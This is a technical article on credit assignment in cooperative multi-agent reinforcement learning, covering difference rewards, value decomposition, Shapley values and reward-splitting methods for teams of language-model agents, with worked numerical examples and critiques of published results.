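Suppose one leader and two followers can attend on night 0 or night 1. G is 1 if all three attend on night 1 and 0 if all three attend on night 0, so the leader should choose night 1. Let the default be night 0. If the designer replaces only the leader's choice, the subtracted term is G for a leader on night 0 with followers on night 1. This combination can never happen, but the formula for G still assigns it a value, say 3. The leader then gets 1 − 3 = −2 for the right choice and 0 − 0 = 0 for the wrong one. If the designer also replaces the followers'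 nights, the leader gets 1 − 0 = 1 for the right choice.

Wolpert and Tumer proved that difference rewards stay aligned when the default replaces everything the agent's action influences, which they call its effect set. The designer needs to know which agents influence which others, but does not have to predict how the system would have developed, because the replacement values can be arbitrary.

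In the experiment, Wolpert and Tumer started with random guesses about each agent's effect set and chose the values of G to make wrong guesses as harmful as possible. Performance was poor and declined. At week 500, the system used past attendance to find, for each agent, the two others whose choices correlated most closely with its own, and added them to that agent's effect set. Performance quickly rose to the optimum. The correlations were easy to find because followers copied their leaders perfectly, and real drivers and radios rarely do that.

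A similar error can arise over time with a single agent. Suppose a team earns 10 per step as long as a pipe is sound. If the pipe leaks, the team earns 9 when a robot holds a bucket under it and 4 when the robot does nothing. Suppose also that the difference reward is computed separately at every step, with doing nothing as the default. The robot then gets 10 − 10 = 0 while the pipe is sound and 9 − 4 = 5 for holding the bucket when it leaks. A robot that maximizes the sum of these rewards will therefore let the pipe break, which lowers the team's earnings by 1 per step. The comparison is correct at each step, but the robot's earlier choice determined whether the pipe was leaking.

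COMA avoids this because its critic estimates the whole future return. If letting the pipe break lowers the team's later rewards, an accurate critic gives that action a lower value at the moment the robot takes it. However, the whole return is harder for the critic to learn to predict.

### Bad equilibria and redundant agents

Better credit does not help agents escape a bad equilibrium. In the climbing game, where the best outcome is 11 but learners get stuck at 7, take C as each agent's default. Agent 1's difference rewards are then:

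| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 11 | −36 | −5 |
| **Agent 1: B** | −30 | 1 | −5 |
| **Agent 1: C** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Against a random partner, A now averages −10, B −11.33 and C 0. Each average is 3.67 lower than with the shared reward, so C still looks best by the same margin. When both agents play B and agent 1 alone switches to A, its reward still falls by 37. Tumer and Wolpert acknowledge that factored rewards rule out only improvements by a single agent. Agents that move at the same time can still overshoot, as the two links could with a shared reward.

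Difference rewards are also an odd measure of who achieved what. Suppose a job is worth 10 to the team and either of two robots can do it alone. If both do it, the team would still have earned 10 without one of them, so each gets a difference reward of 0. If the job needs both robots, each gets 10, and the rewards add up to twice what the team earned.

These numbers are correct for choosing the next action, because a redundant robot adds nothing at that moment. But a robot that gets 0 whether it works or stays idle has no reason to keep working, and if both stop at once, the team loses everything. The designer also can't use these rewards to decide which robots to keep, because both would appear dispensable. A fairer division has to include what each robot adds to smaller teams as well, as the Shapley value does.

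## Dividing a team's value among its members

If two robots both do a job that either could do alone, each gets a difference reward of 0, even though the team earned 10. A designer who wants the robots' shares to add up to the team's total can instead divide the team's value among them. Value decomposition learns a division during training, while the Shapley value is a formula for calculating one.

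### A sum of agent values

The paper in which Sunehag and colleagues described lazy agents also proposed a remedy, value-decomposition networks, or VDN. Each agent i has a network that estimates a number Qᵢ from the agent's own history of observations hᵢ and its action aᵢ. The team's value is the sum of these numbers:

Q_team ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)

The agents receive only the shared reward r, so the trainer can check only the sum. After each step it computes

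error = r + γ × (sum of the agents' highest next values) − (sum of their current values)

and adjusts all the networks to shrink the error. Suppose two agents value their last actions of an episode at 3 and 4, and the team then earns 9. The error is 2, so both values rise. Over many episodes, an action that tends to come before high team rewards, whatever the others do, ends up with a high value. An action that makes no difference ends up level with its alternatives.

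The estimated team value is a sum of the agents' values, so it is largest when each agent picks the action with the highest value in its own network. No agent has to know what the others observe. The networks are also small. Liang and colleagues' four car-to-car links, with 16 actions each, would need 64 values per situation instead of one for each of the 65,536 combinations of actions. In two-player maze games, Sunehag and colleagues found that VDN did much better than either a single learner choosing for both players or two independent learners with the shared reward.

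The individual values are poor measures of contribution, though. If the trainer added 5 to all of one agent's values and subtracted 5 from all of another's, the sum and the agents' choices would stay the same. *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (2025) similarly criticizes decomposition methods in general for making it hard to tell how much each agent contributed.

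A sum also assumes that an action adds the same amount whatever the other agents do, which is false when agents interfere.

### A monotone mix

QMIX, which Tabish Rashid and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces the sum with a more flexible function. The one restriction is that raising an agent's value must never lower the team's value.

∂Q_team/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

A small mixing network computes the function. In the version that Wang, Zong and colleagues, in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Power Control in Wireless Networks with Frequency Reuse*, use for radios, it is

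Q_team = ELU(qW₁ + b₁)w₂ + b₂

where q is the list of agent values. ELU is an increasing function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and squeezes negative ones into the range from −1 to 0. A second network takes in the state of the whole system and produces the weights W₁ and w₂ and the biases b₁ and b₂, so the mix can change with the situation. Taking the absolute value of every weight enforces the restriction. The agents need neither network once training ends.

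The restriction guarantees the individual-global-max condition, which means that if every agent picks the action it values most, the resulting joint action has the highest team value. In any joint action, switching agent 1 to the action it values most cannot lower Q₁, so it cannot lower Q_team either. The same is true when each of the other agents switches in turn, so the joint action they end up with is worth at least as much to the team as any other.

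Monotonicity is sufficient for the individual-global-max condition but not necessary. Suppose two links share one channel and their shared reward is the total rate. The team does better with link 1 on when link 2 is off, and with link 1 off when link 2 is on. A monotone mix has to rank link 1's actions the same way in both cases, so it cannot represent this reward. The individual-global-max condition is still easy to meet. If link 1 values "on" more and link 2 values "off" more, their preferred actions form one of the two best joint actions.

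Suppose the links try all four joint actions equally often. The fits with the smallest squared error are then:

| Joint action | True total rate | Best sum | Best monotone function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | 0 | 1.26 | 0 |
| One on | 3.46 | 2.20 | 2.93 |
| Both on | 1.87 | 3.13 | 2.93 |

In both fits, each link values "on" above "off". Both links transmit, and the total is 1.87, just as with selfish links.

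The fit changes with the data. If each link transmits 95% of the time, both kinds of fit rank "off" first for both links, and if both switch, the total falls to 0. A plain shared reward allows the same overshoot when both links change at once. Once one link happens to be mostly on and the other mostly off, the fits support that arrangement.

Decomposition doesn't remove the trap in the climbing game either. When the agents act at random, the best-fitting sum of individual values ranks each agent's actions by their average payoff over the partner's actions, so both agents again prefer the mediocre action C.

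### Decomposition on a cellular network

Experiments can measure how much the restriction reduces performance on a realistic radio network. Wang, Zong and colleagues simulated seven base stations, 800 meters apart, that all transmitted on the same channel. Every 20 milliseconds, each station set its power anywhere from zero to the maximum, using only three numbers: the strength of its own channel, the interference and noise at its receiver, and its own previous power. Nasir and Guo's transmitters each used 57 numbers, many of them from neighbors.

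The original QMIX handles only a fixed list of actions. To allow continuous power levels, the researchers gave each station a policy network that chose its power and two critics that estimated the value of that choice. The mix used the lower of the two estimates because learned critics tend to overestimate value. A central server trained all these networks with the total rate as the shared reward, and each station periodically downloaded its own policy.

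After about 7,000 decisions, or 140 seconds of simulated time, the stations performed nearly as well as two standard optimizers that knew every channel. In a later test with one phone per station, the stations averaged 2.82 bits per second per hertz per link, compared with 2.86 for one of the optimizers. The learned policy ran 16 to 22 times as fast as the optimizers with seven cells, and more than 30 times as fast with 14.

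The learned policy did worse when all the phones were far from their stations. It reached 98% of the optimizer's rate when phones could be anywhere from 50 to 400 meters from their station, but 75% when all of them were at least 350 meters away, near the edges of the cells. The stations were still cooperating there, since transmitting at full power everywhere reached only 51%. Interference is strongest at the edges, where the best power for one station depends most on what its neighbors do. A monotone mix represents that kind of dependence badly, although the lack of information about neighbors may explain the loss just as well.

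At the opposite extreme, where the researchers made signals fade very quickly with distance, there was little to gain from learning a policy. Full power gave 4.91 and the learned policy gave 4.81.

Wang, Zong and colleagues justify the restriction by arguing that a transmitter whose value lowered the team's could set its power to zero. The two-link example shows why this is not enough, since whether a link should be silent depends on the other link. Their comparison with other learning methods also leaves the benefit of decomposition unclear. Agents trained on their own rates ended up near full power, as expected when each link maximizes only its own rate. But the researchers did not train agents on the total rate without a mixing network, so the improvement could come mostly from the shared reward.

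### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, divides a team's value by considering smaller teams as well. Let v(C) be the value that a group C can produce. If the agents join one at a time, each adds some amount on arrival, and an agent's Shapley value is the average of that amount over all possible orders. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Shapley Q-value*, give the formula for a team of n agents:

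Shapleyᵢ = sum over groups C without i of [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

Here |C| is the number of agents in C, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of C arrive before agent i.

With the two interchangeable robots, whichever arrives first adds 10 and the other adds 0, so each has a Shapley value of 5. Now suppose a truck and two loading robots, A and B, can earn 12 points for a delivery that needs the truck and at least one loader.

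| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | Truck adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, truck | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| A, truck, B | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| B, A, truck | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| B, truck, A | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Truck, A, B | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Truck, B, A | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| **Average** | **2** | **2** | **8** |

The difference rewards would be 0, 0 and 12, so the loaders would get no credit, even though the truck can't deliver without at least one of them. Unlike difference rewards, Shapley values always add up to the team's value.

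Here, a division is "fair" if the shares add up to the whole, an agent that never adds anything gets nothing, and two agents that add the same amount to every group get the same share. In a later thesis, *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wang (2024) adds that a share should reflect the agent's contribution. These conditions do not cover need, effort, or how well the system serves its users.

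### When a fair share is a bad incentive

A division that is fair in this sense can still reward agents for harming the team. In the two-link example, let silence be the default for a link outside the group. A link that transmits alone has a Shapley value of 3.46, and a silent one has 0. If both transmit, the first to join the group adds 3.46 and the second adds 1.87 − 3.46 = −1.59, so each gets the average, 0.93. A silent link therefore gains 0.93 by transmitting alongside the other, even though this lowers the team's total from 3.46 to 1.87.

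These values equal the links' own rates, so if each link maximizes its Shapley value, both transmit. This brings back the conflict that the shared reward removed.

The table compares three ways of rewarding the links. The first divides the total rate equally among them, so each link receives the shared reward, scaled down.

| Reward | Each link, both on | Active link, other off | Silent link, other on |
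|---|---|---|---|
| Half the total rate | 0.93 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Difference reward | −1.59 | 3.46 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.93 | 3.46 | 0 |

When both links are on, one of them should switch off. Doing so would raise its reward from 0.93 to 1.73 if each link receives half the total, and from −1.59 to 0 if each receives its difference reward. If each receives its Shapley value, the reward of the link that switches off would fall from 0.93 to 0.

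This happens because the Shapley value also depends on smaller teams. When agent i changes its action, its Shapley value changes by an average of the effects on G in every group it could join, while its difference reward changes only by the effect in the actual team. For link 1, half of the average comes from a hypothetical channel without link 2, where transmitting does no harm.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues defend the Shapley value with a theorem about convex games, in which an agent adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one inside it. In these games, no subgroup could earn more on its own than the Shapley value gives its members. Interfering radios don't form a convex game, because a link adds less when others are already transmitting. Redundant agents also break the assumption, as when loader A adds 12 points if only the truck is present but nothing once loader B is there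 too. The Shapley value then gives A and the truck 10 points together, although they could earn 12 without B.

Their argument also replaces the maximum of the sum of all shares with the sum of each agent's maximum share. That step works only if no agent can raise its share by lowering the others' shares. A designer can safely use Shapley values to report each agent's contribution, but should check for interference before using them to train agents.

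### Learning the shares

The exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as the team grows, because each agent in a team of n can join 2ⁿ⁻¹ groups, which is 4 in a team of three and 524,288 in a team of 20. A designer can instead draw M random orders in which the agents join and average what the agent adds in each. With one draw, the estimate for loader A is 12 one time in six and 0 otherwise, so it has a standard deviation of 4.5 around the true value of 2. With 100 draws, the standard deviation falls to 0.45.

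Wang, Zhang and colleagues turned the Shapley value into a learning signal called the Shapley Q-value. For each agent, a critic receives the state and the actions of the agents earlier in a random order, with all other actions set to zero. It estimates how much the agent adds to the group's future return. The agent's Shapley Q-value is the average of these estimates over M random orders, and the agent adjusts its policy to raise it.

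The team receives only a shared reward, so the critics learn as they do in VDN. The trainer compares the sum of all the shares with the reward plus the discounted sum of the shares at the next step. Many different divisions fit the data equally well, because this comparison checks only the total and the full team acts at every step, so the data don't include what a smaller team would have earned. The learned shares may therefore differ from true Shapley values. Wang's thesis acknowledges a problem with approximating contributions directly in this way and proposes another algorithm to address it.

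In a game where three agents spread out across three targets, more draws made learning faster, but one draw per estimate did nearly as well in the end. The researchers used a single draw in their other tests. In the hardest of three traffic simulations, with up to 20 cars and four junctions, their method avoided collisions in 87.0% of episodes. COMA, which trains agents on a learned counterfactual, reached 85.3%, and a method with independent critics reached 65.0%. In the easiest simulation, almost all methods reached about 93%.

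The fairness test used a game in which three predators chase one prey, and predators nearer the prey were expected to deserve more credit. The correlation between an agent's credit and the inverse of its distance from the prey was 0.32, compared with 0.13 for COMA. This was higher than for the other methods but still weak. Distance is also an imperfect measure of contribution, since a predator that blocks an escape route from far away may matter more than one that follows closely behind the prey.

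### Dividing one final reward over time

Some teams receive a single reward at the end of an episode, so a designer has to divide it over time as well as between agents. Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method called TAR², for temporal-agent reward redistribution. If R is the final reward, agent i's part of it at step t is

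rᵢ,ₜ = (weight of agent i at step t) × (weight of step t) × R

The step weights add up to 1 over the episode, and the agent weights add up to 1 at each step, so the parts add up to R. Suppose R is 20, step 2 has a weight of 0.5, and agent 1 has a weight of 0.8 at that step. Agent 1 then gets 20 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 8 for what it did at step 2.

A neural network learns the weights from past episodes by predicting rewards that add up to R. In *TAR²*, Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025) added the final situation to the network's inputs, so that the weights for earlier actions could depend on how the episode ended. They also trained the network to predict each agent's actions, which helped it represent cause and effect.

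In a simulated battle of five marines against six, the 2024 version beat other ways of spreading the reward but did worse than a hand-designed reward at every step. The 2025 version learned faster and scored higher than its competitors in three battles and three soccer tasks, and in soccer it matched or beat the hand-designed rewards.

Both papers also claim a proof that TAR² preserves optimal policies. The proof relies on potential-based reward shaping, which adds a bonus to each step:

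bonus = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

The potential Φ is a number attached to each state. With γ = 1, each intermediate state's potential is added once and subtracted once, so the bonuses add up to Φ(last state) − Φ(first state) and detours earn nothing extra. By a known theorem, such bonuses leave the equilibria unchanged, provided Φ depends only on the state.

The potential in the TAR² proof contains R, the final reward of the whole episode. Two episodes can pass through the same state and end with different rewards, so the potential is not a function of the state, and the theorem doesn't apply.

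For example, plan X might earn the team 10 with agent 1's total share at 30%, while plan Y earns 8 with agent 1's share at 90%. In the proof, agent 1 receives the original reward plus its share, so it gets 10 + 3 = 13 from X and 8 + 7.2 = 15.2 from Y. It therefore prefers Y, although the team does better with X. The papers' second proof, that TAR² leaves the direction of each policy update unchanged, has the same gap, because the factor multiplying each episode's reward can differ between episodes.

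If each agent's total share were the same in every episode, the ranking of plans would not change, but an agent would not get a larger share in episodes where it did more. The case for TAR² therefore rests on the experiments.

### Simpler learners that keep up

Many teams learn well without explicit division of credit. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. In independent PPO (IPPO), each agent has its own critic, which receives only that agent's observations. In multi-agent PPO (MAPPO), the agents train with a central critic. When the agents share a reward, neither method estimates how much each agent contributed to it.

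Even so, *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which proposes its own credit-assignment method, describes MAPPO and IPPO as the best policy-gradient methods of their type on a standard set of *StarCraft* battles. It also cites three earlier studies in which IPPO was competitive with MAPPO.

One likely reason is that the teams are small. In a team of five, each agent's reward contains noise from only four others, and simulated battles take little compute to repeat, so a learner can average that noise out.

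IPPO also has fewer settings to tune and no single network that grows as agents are added, according to *EU-ETS under attack?* (2026), a study of the power sector and carbon prices. However, the study notes that IPPO is not guaranteed to avoid credit-assignment problems.

*An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) compared eleven methods on several sets of fully cooperative tasks. The four most consistent were MAPPO, MAA2C (a simpler method with a central critic), CDS (which encourages agents to behave differently from one another), and QPLEX. QPLEX is a decomposition method that drops the monotone restriction but keeps the individual-global-max condition, and it generally did better than QMIX. A good decomposition can therefore compete with a shared critic, but these results give no reason to expect it to do better on every task.

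### When explicit credit helps

Comparisons between whole algorithms can't show how much credit assignment matters, because the algorithms differ in many other ways. In *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, Moghaddasi (2026) kept MAPPO fixed and changed the feedback. Eight simulated agents (four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft) fought a fire that spread randomly across a grid. The simulator could replay any moment with the same random events but without one agent's work, which gave an exact difference reward for each step.

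The score measures how long the map burned, so lower is better. Each result summarizes eight training runs, tested on 30 new fires.

| Feedback | Burn score |
|---|---|
| Shared reward | 26.6% |
| Local reward for treating cells at or near the fire | 24.7% |
| Exact difference reward | 20.9% |
| Credit from a learned critic, as in COMA | 27.0% |

The exact difference reward beat each of the others in all eight paired runs. Its lead grew when Moghaddasi required ground crews to carry water and allowed them to start firebreaks from burned ground. Under these rules, the scores (lower is better) were 11.3% with the difference reward, 17.5% with the local reward and 21.2% with the shared reward.

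The difference reward counted only the burning an agent prevented within the same step, so, as in the example of the leaking pipe, an agent could in principle earn more by letting a fire grow and then fighting it. The burn score would have risen if this had been a serious problem, but it fell.

The learned critic also gave each agent its own credit, but it did no better than the shared reward. Half of the policies trained with it stopped changing because of a limit on the network's outputs. Removing the limit did not help, and the policies without it scored 27.3%.

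Moghaddasi then checked four of the critics by replaying each possible action to the end of the episode. The critics accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the team's return, but the credit they gave to individual actions was 9 to 16 times too large, and 20 to 42 times too large when measured more precisely with more replays. A critic can predict the return from the size of the fire alone, which gives almost no information about the effect of one crew's choice. The critics also ranked the 20 actions almost identically for crews, bulldozers and aircraft, as they had before training.

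The experiment did not test value decomposition or Shapley values, so the credit they assign could be better or worse. It does show that designers should not accept a critic's credit just because the critic predicts returns well. Computing exact credit requires a simulator that can repeat the same random events. When the two replays of a step used different random events, the variance of the credit was 934 times as large, and nearly half the samples made useful work look harmful.

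## Assigning credit in teams of language-model agents

Language-model agents act by writing messages. *End-to-End Optimization of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Search Systems via Heterogeneous-Group-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a search team in which one agent turns a user's question into search queries, a second picks the most relevant results, and a third writes the answer. If the team receives only a score for the answer, a low score does not show whether the queries, the choice of results or the final reasoning was at fault.

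A team of language-model agents fits the same Dec-POMDP model as a team of radios. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes a version in which an agent's observation is its prompt, its action is the complete response it writes, and all the agents share one reward. But COMA's average over every possible action can't be computed here, because there are too many possible responses to list. The agents also usually take turns, so an early message changes what later agents read.

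Some messages call a tool, such as a search engine, or create further agents and give them tasks. Zhang's (2026) survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, separates five decisions that a team can learn: when to create an agent, which agent gets a task, how agents communicate, how to combine their results and when to stop. Among the 84 works Zhang collected up to May 2026, only one estimated the value of individual messages by comparing them with alternatives, and none explicitly trained the decision to stop. Deployed teams can be far larger than those in research papers. According to Zhang, Moonshot reports that its Kimi K2.6 system coordinates up to 300 sub-agents over 4,000 steps. Repeating a run of that size many times to find out which step mattered would take a great deal of computation.

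### Group-relative policy optimization

Most of the methods for these teams extend group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO, a policy-gradient method that needs no critic. The model answers the same question several times, and the trainer scores each answer and computes

advantage = (score − group's mean score) / group's standard deviation

Suppose one of four answers is right and scores 1, and the others score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all four answers get the same score, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

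### One score for the whole team

The simplest extension treats a complete team run as one answer. In multi-agent GRPO, or MAGRPO, the team attempts the same task several times. As *MAS-OPD* (2026) describes it, for each turn the trainer adds up the team's rewards from that turn to the end of the run, subtracts the average across the attempts, and gives every agent in that run the same advantage. *DecArena* (2026), which evaluates large decentralized teams, uses the same principle, so every decision in a relatively successful run gets a positive signal.

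In the example above, suppose the search agent found the right document in one of the three failed runs, but the answering agent misread it. MAGRPO subtracts the average reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so the search agent still gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. Telling good searches from bad ones therefore takes many runs, each requiring several language-model calls.

A second difficulty is that the runs diverge. By the third message, each run has its own history, so the agents are responding to different prompts. A mediocre message can get a high advantage because an earlier agent in the same run has already done the hard part.

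*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports a comparison of MAGRPO with methods that train a critic. The two approaches performed similarly on short tasks with frequent rewards, but a central critic was considerably better on long tasks with rare rewards, where a single score covers the most decisions.

### Separate averages for each agent

*Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that GRPO can make an agent's advantages too large by scaling them with the mean and standard deviation of all the team's runs. Suppose a team answers a question eight times and is right seven times, and its search agent acts in only two of these runs, one right and one wrong. The mean score over all eight runs is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the search agent gets an advantage of 0.38 for the right run and −2.65 for the wrong one. Its average squared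 advantage is 3.57, although GRPO's scaling should keep it at 1. Large advantages cause large changes in the policy, and Feng and colleagues observed sudden spikes in the size of the updates.

Dr. MAS uses the same final scores but normalizes them separately for each agent, counting only the steps at which that agent acted. The search agent in the example then gets normalized scores of 1 and −1.

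They tested it on two kinds of team. In the math team, one agent proposed a solution and a verifier accepted it or asked for another attempt. In the search team, a verifier decided whether more evidence was needed, a search agent looked for it, and a third agent wrote the answer. They ran each team in four setups, combining two model sizes with either one network shared by all agents or a separate network for each. Average accuracy over the four setups rose from 57.6% with ordinary GRPO to 60.8% on math, and from 34.7% to 40.0% on search.

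Most of the gain on search came from one setup, in which each agent had its own 7-billion-parameter model. With ordinary GRPO, this team learned not to call its search agent and scored 28.0%, compared with 43.8% with Dr. MAS. The average gain in the other three setups was 1.8 percentage points. Dr. MAS therefore mainly protects against unstable training. It does not divide credit within a run, so a good search in a failed run still gets a negative advantage. Feng and colleagues list credit assignment among the problems it leaves unsolved.

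### Different rewards for main agents and sub-agents

Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, changed the rewards as well as the averages. In their method, M-GRPO, a main agent plans, delegates searches to a sub-agent and writes the answer. The main agent's reward depends on whether its answer is correct and in the right format. Each report from the sub-agent earns

reward = 0.1 × (valid format) + 0.4 × (final answer correct) + 0.5 × (another language model's rating of the report)

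An invalid format reduces the whole reward to 0.

Suppose the ratings run from 0 to 1. A good report rated 0.8 receives a reward of 0.5 even if the main agent misuses it, whereas the final score alone would give it nothing. A poor report rated 0.2 receives 0.6 if the main agent finds the right answer anyway. The rating reduces the effect of the main agent's mistakes but does not remove it.

The main agent may call the sub-agent once in one run and five times in another. The trainer copies or drops the sub-agent's reports at random until each run has eight, so that every run has the same weight. Each question has eight runs, so the trainer normalizes the sub-agent's rewards within a group of 64 reports and the main agent's rewards within a separate group of eight answers.

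Hong and colleagues trained 30-billion-parameter models to answer difficult questions by searching the web. On three benchmarks, training both the main agent and the sub-agent gave better results than training only the main agent or training a single agent with the same tools. Neither comparison isolates the effect of credit assignment, because the sub-agent was frozen in the first and the single agent trained on half as many processors in the second. The study did not include a team trained on a shared final score alone, so the gain over that approach is unknown.

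### Removing one worker at a time

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, a method for teams in which a planner assigns subtasks to workers. All of them use the same model with different prompts. After a run, the trainer masks one worker's contribution, lets the planner answer without it, and computes

credit = team's score − score without this worker

The worker's reward is 0.9 times the team's score, plus 0.9 times this credit, plus 0.1 times the share of its tool calls that were valid. In a successful run with only valid tool calls, a worker whose removal would have spoiled the answer receives 1.9, and one whose removal would have made no difference receives 1.0. The trainer then normalizes each agent's rewards separately.

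SHARP removes each worker once from the full team, so a worker's credit is a difference reward with absence as the default. The "S" in the name stands for Shapley, but the method does not sample groups of different sizes, as an estimate of the Shapley value would.

In one run, the team had to find what percentage of the world's Jews belonged to the largest Jewish group in 1931. A worker searched the web, and the team correctly answered 92%. With the worker's report masked, the planner guessed 85%, so the worker's credit was 1.

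Another question asked which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker reported, accurately, that formal parties did not yet exist, and the team answered accordingly. When the report was masked, the planner answered "Democratic-Republican". The researchers present this worker as an example of a harmful one, because the planner's answer without the report was the one marked correct. The subtraction worked as intended, but an error in the scoring made an accurate report count against the worker.

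The planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, counting negative credits as 0. If one useful worker has a credit of 1, adding two useless workers lowers the average to 1/3. This discourages the planner from creating agents it doesn't need. However, a harmful worker lowers the planner's credit no more than a useless one does.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on one benchmark, MuSiQue, and tested it on four. SHARP averaged 32.56%, compared with 30.81% for the best team with a shared reward. On MuSiQue, the scores were 50.76% and 47.00%, a difference of seven to eight of the 200 test questions. The MuSiQue score was 47.60% when only the planner received SHARP's credit and 48.00% when only the workers did, so most of the gain appeared only when both received it.

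After training, about 13% of the calls to workers had positive credit and 4% had negative credit. The other 83% made no difference to the score, though some of these calls may have been redundant rather than useless.

### Replaying a run with one message changed

Removing a worker also changes what the other agents read. An agent that normally receives a plan may respond unusually to an empty message. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proved that more runs do not remove the resulting error. Its method, C3, replaces a message with another that the same agent could have written.

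If the record of a run contains everything that affects what happens next, the trainer can restore the run to the point just before a message, have the agent write several alternatives, and let the rest of the team finish the task several times from each. An alternative's credit is the average final score of the runs that continue from it, minus the average for the other alternatives.

Chen and colleagues trained a team in which one agent wrote a plan and another wrote the solution. For each question, the trainer sampled two plans and four solutions from each plan. If three of the four solutions from plan A are right, but only one from plan B, then plan A gets 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, its success rate minus plan B's, and plan B gets −0.5. A right solution from plan A gets 1 − 2/3 = 0.33, because two of the other three solutions from that plan were also right. The wrong one gets 0 − 1 = −1. Its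 failure lowers plan A's credit but leaves it positive.

The wildfire simulator needed identical random events in both replays to give precise credit. Language models write a new continuation each time, so C3 relies on averaging. With n alternatives and c continuations of each, the random error in one message's credit has variance

σ²n / (c(n − 1))

where σ² is the variance of the final score for a given message. With four alternatives and four continuations, that is σ²/3. The number of agents does not appear in the formula, whereas the noise in a shared reward can grow with every agent added to the team.

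To check the method, Chen and colleagues compared its ranking of alternative messages with a separate ranking based on 16 new continuations of each message. When the method used four continuations per message, the rank correlation was 0.69, close to the 0.73 between two rankings that each used 16. A learned critic trained on the same runs reached only 0.29.

They then trained the two agents with each kind of credit, using a 4-billion-parameter model and eight runs per question. The table shows percent accuracy on four math benchmarks, averaged over five training runs.

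| Credit | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | CMATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central critic (MAPPO) | 69.3 | 3.3 | 95.3 | 92.9 |
| Shared score (MAGRPO) | 74.5 | 5.3 | 96.1 | 93.4 |
| Replay (C3) | 82.8 | 8.0 | 96.3 | 93.4 |

The gain of 8.3 points on MATH500 is the clearest evidence that better credit assignment can improve a language-model team, since the methods had the same team, starting model and number of runs. The gain may depend on the limit of 512 tokens per message (a token is a word or part of a word). With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the average gain over the starting model on four benchmarks was 2.3 points for C3 and 1.2 for MAPPO, with only one trained model for each method. MAGRPO's training became unstable at this limit.

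Replay becomes less informative in longer chains of agents. Chen and colleagues split the continuations of each opening message into two halves, ranked the messages using each half, and compared the rankings. The rank correlation was 0.64 in a chain of two agents, 0.15 in a chain of five and 0.01 in a chain of ten. This was mainly because the opening message in the ten-agent chain hardly affected the final score, so there was little to rank. By Chen and colleagues' estimates of signal and noise, each half would need roughly 100 continuations per message to rank the messages as consistently as two continuations do in the two-agent chain.

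The method also fails if something outside the record affects the outcome. A trainer can restore the text of a conversation, but can't restore a website that has since changed or undo an email that an agent has already sent. Tool results and stored memories must also be in the record, unless the trainer can resample them from the same distribution.

### Lazy agents in language-model teams

Language-model agents can become lazy in the sense described earlier, with one agent doing almost all the work. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Li and colleagues found this problem in ReMA, a system in which a planning agent and a reasoning agent take turns solving math problems. Both agents use the same model with different prompts and learn from the final score. After training, the reasoning agent often left its messages blank or only summarized what the planner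 had written.

Zhang and colleagues measured laziness by blocking the model's access to one message and recording how much its predictions for the next message changed. Both agents had substantial influence at first, but during training the reasoning agent's influence dropped almost to zero while the planner's grew. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 75.0% to 74.4%.

They trace the problem partly to the training formula, which divides each run's update by its number of turns. Suppose a two-turn run and a four-turn run both succeed with an advantage of 1. Each turn has a weight of 1/2 in the two-turn run and 1/4 in the four-turn run, so each turn in the shorter run gets twice as much reinforcement. Lazy runs had fewer turns early in training, so they benefited.

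This explanation is incomplete because the same division gives each turn of a short run a larger penalty when the run fails. Zhang and colleagues write that a failed short run gets a smaller penalty, but their formula implies the opposite. The division should therefore favor laziness only when lazy runs succeed often enough, as they might on easy problems that the planner can solve alone.

Instructing the agents not to give trivial responses raised the MATH500 score to 75.6%, but the reasoning agent still had less influence than before training. Zhang and colleagues then combined three changes to the training:

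- They removed the division by the number of turns.
- They rewarded influence, measured by how much deleting a message changed the probability of the next one. To make the estimate steadier, they averaged it over messages with similar meanings from different runs.
- They let the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. A restart earned a reward if ignoring the old work made a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.

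With all three changes, a 7-billion-parameter team averaged 58.4% over seven math benchmarks, compared with 52.0% for ReMA. Each change appeared to help, since removing any one lowered the score on all four benchmarks used for that test. Some of these drops were small in absolute terms. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the complete method solved six and the versions missing one change solved four or five.

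As in simulated teams, a reward for influence does not separate helpful messages from misleading ones, so the final score must still do that.

### Language models as judges of credit

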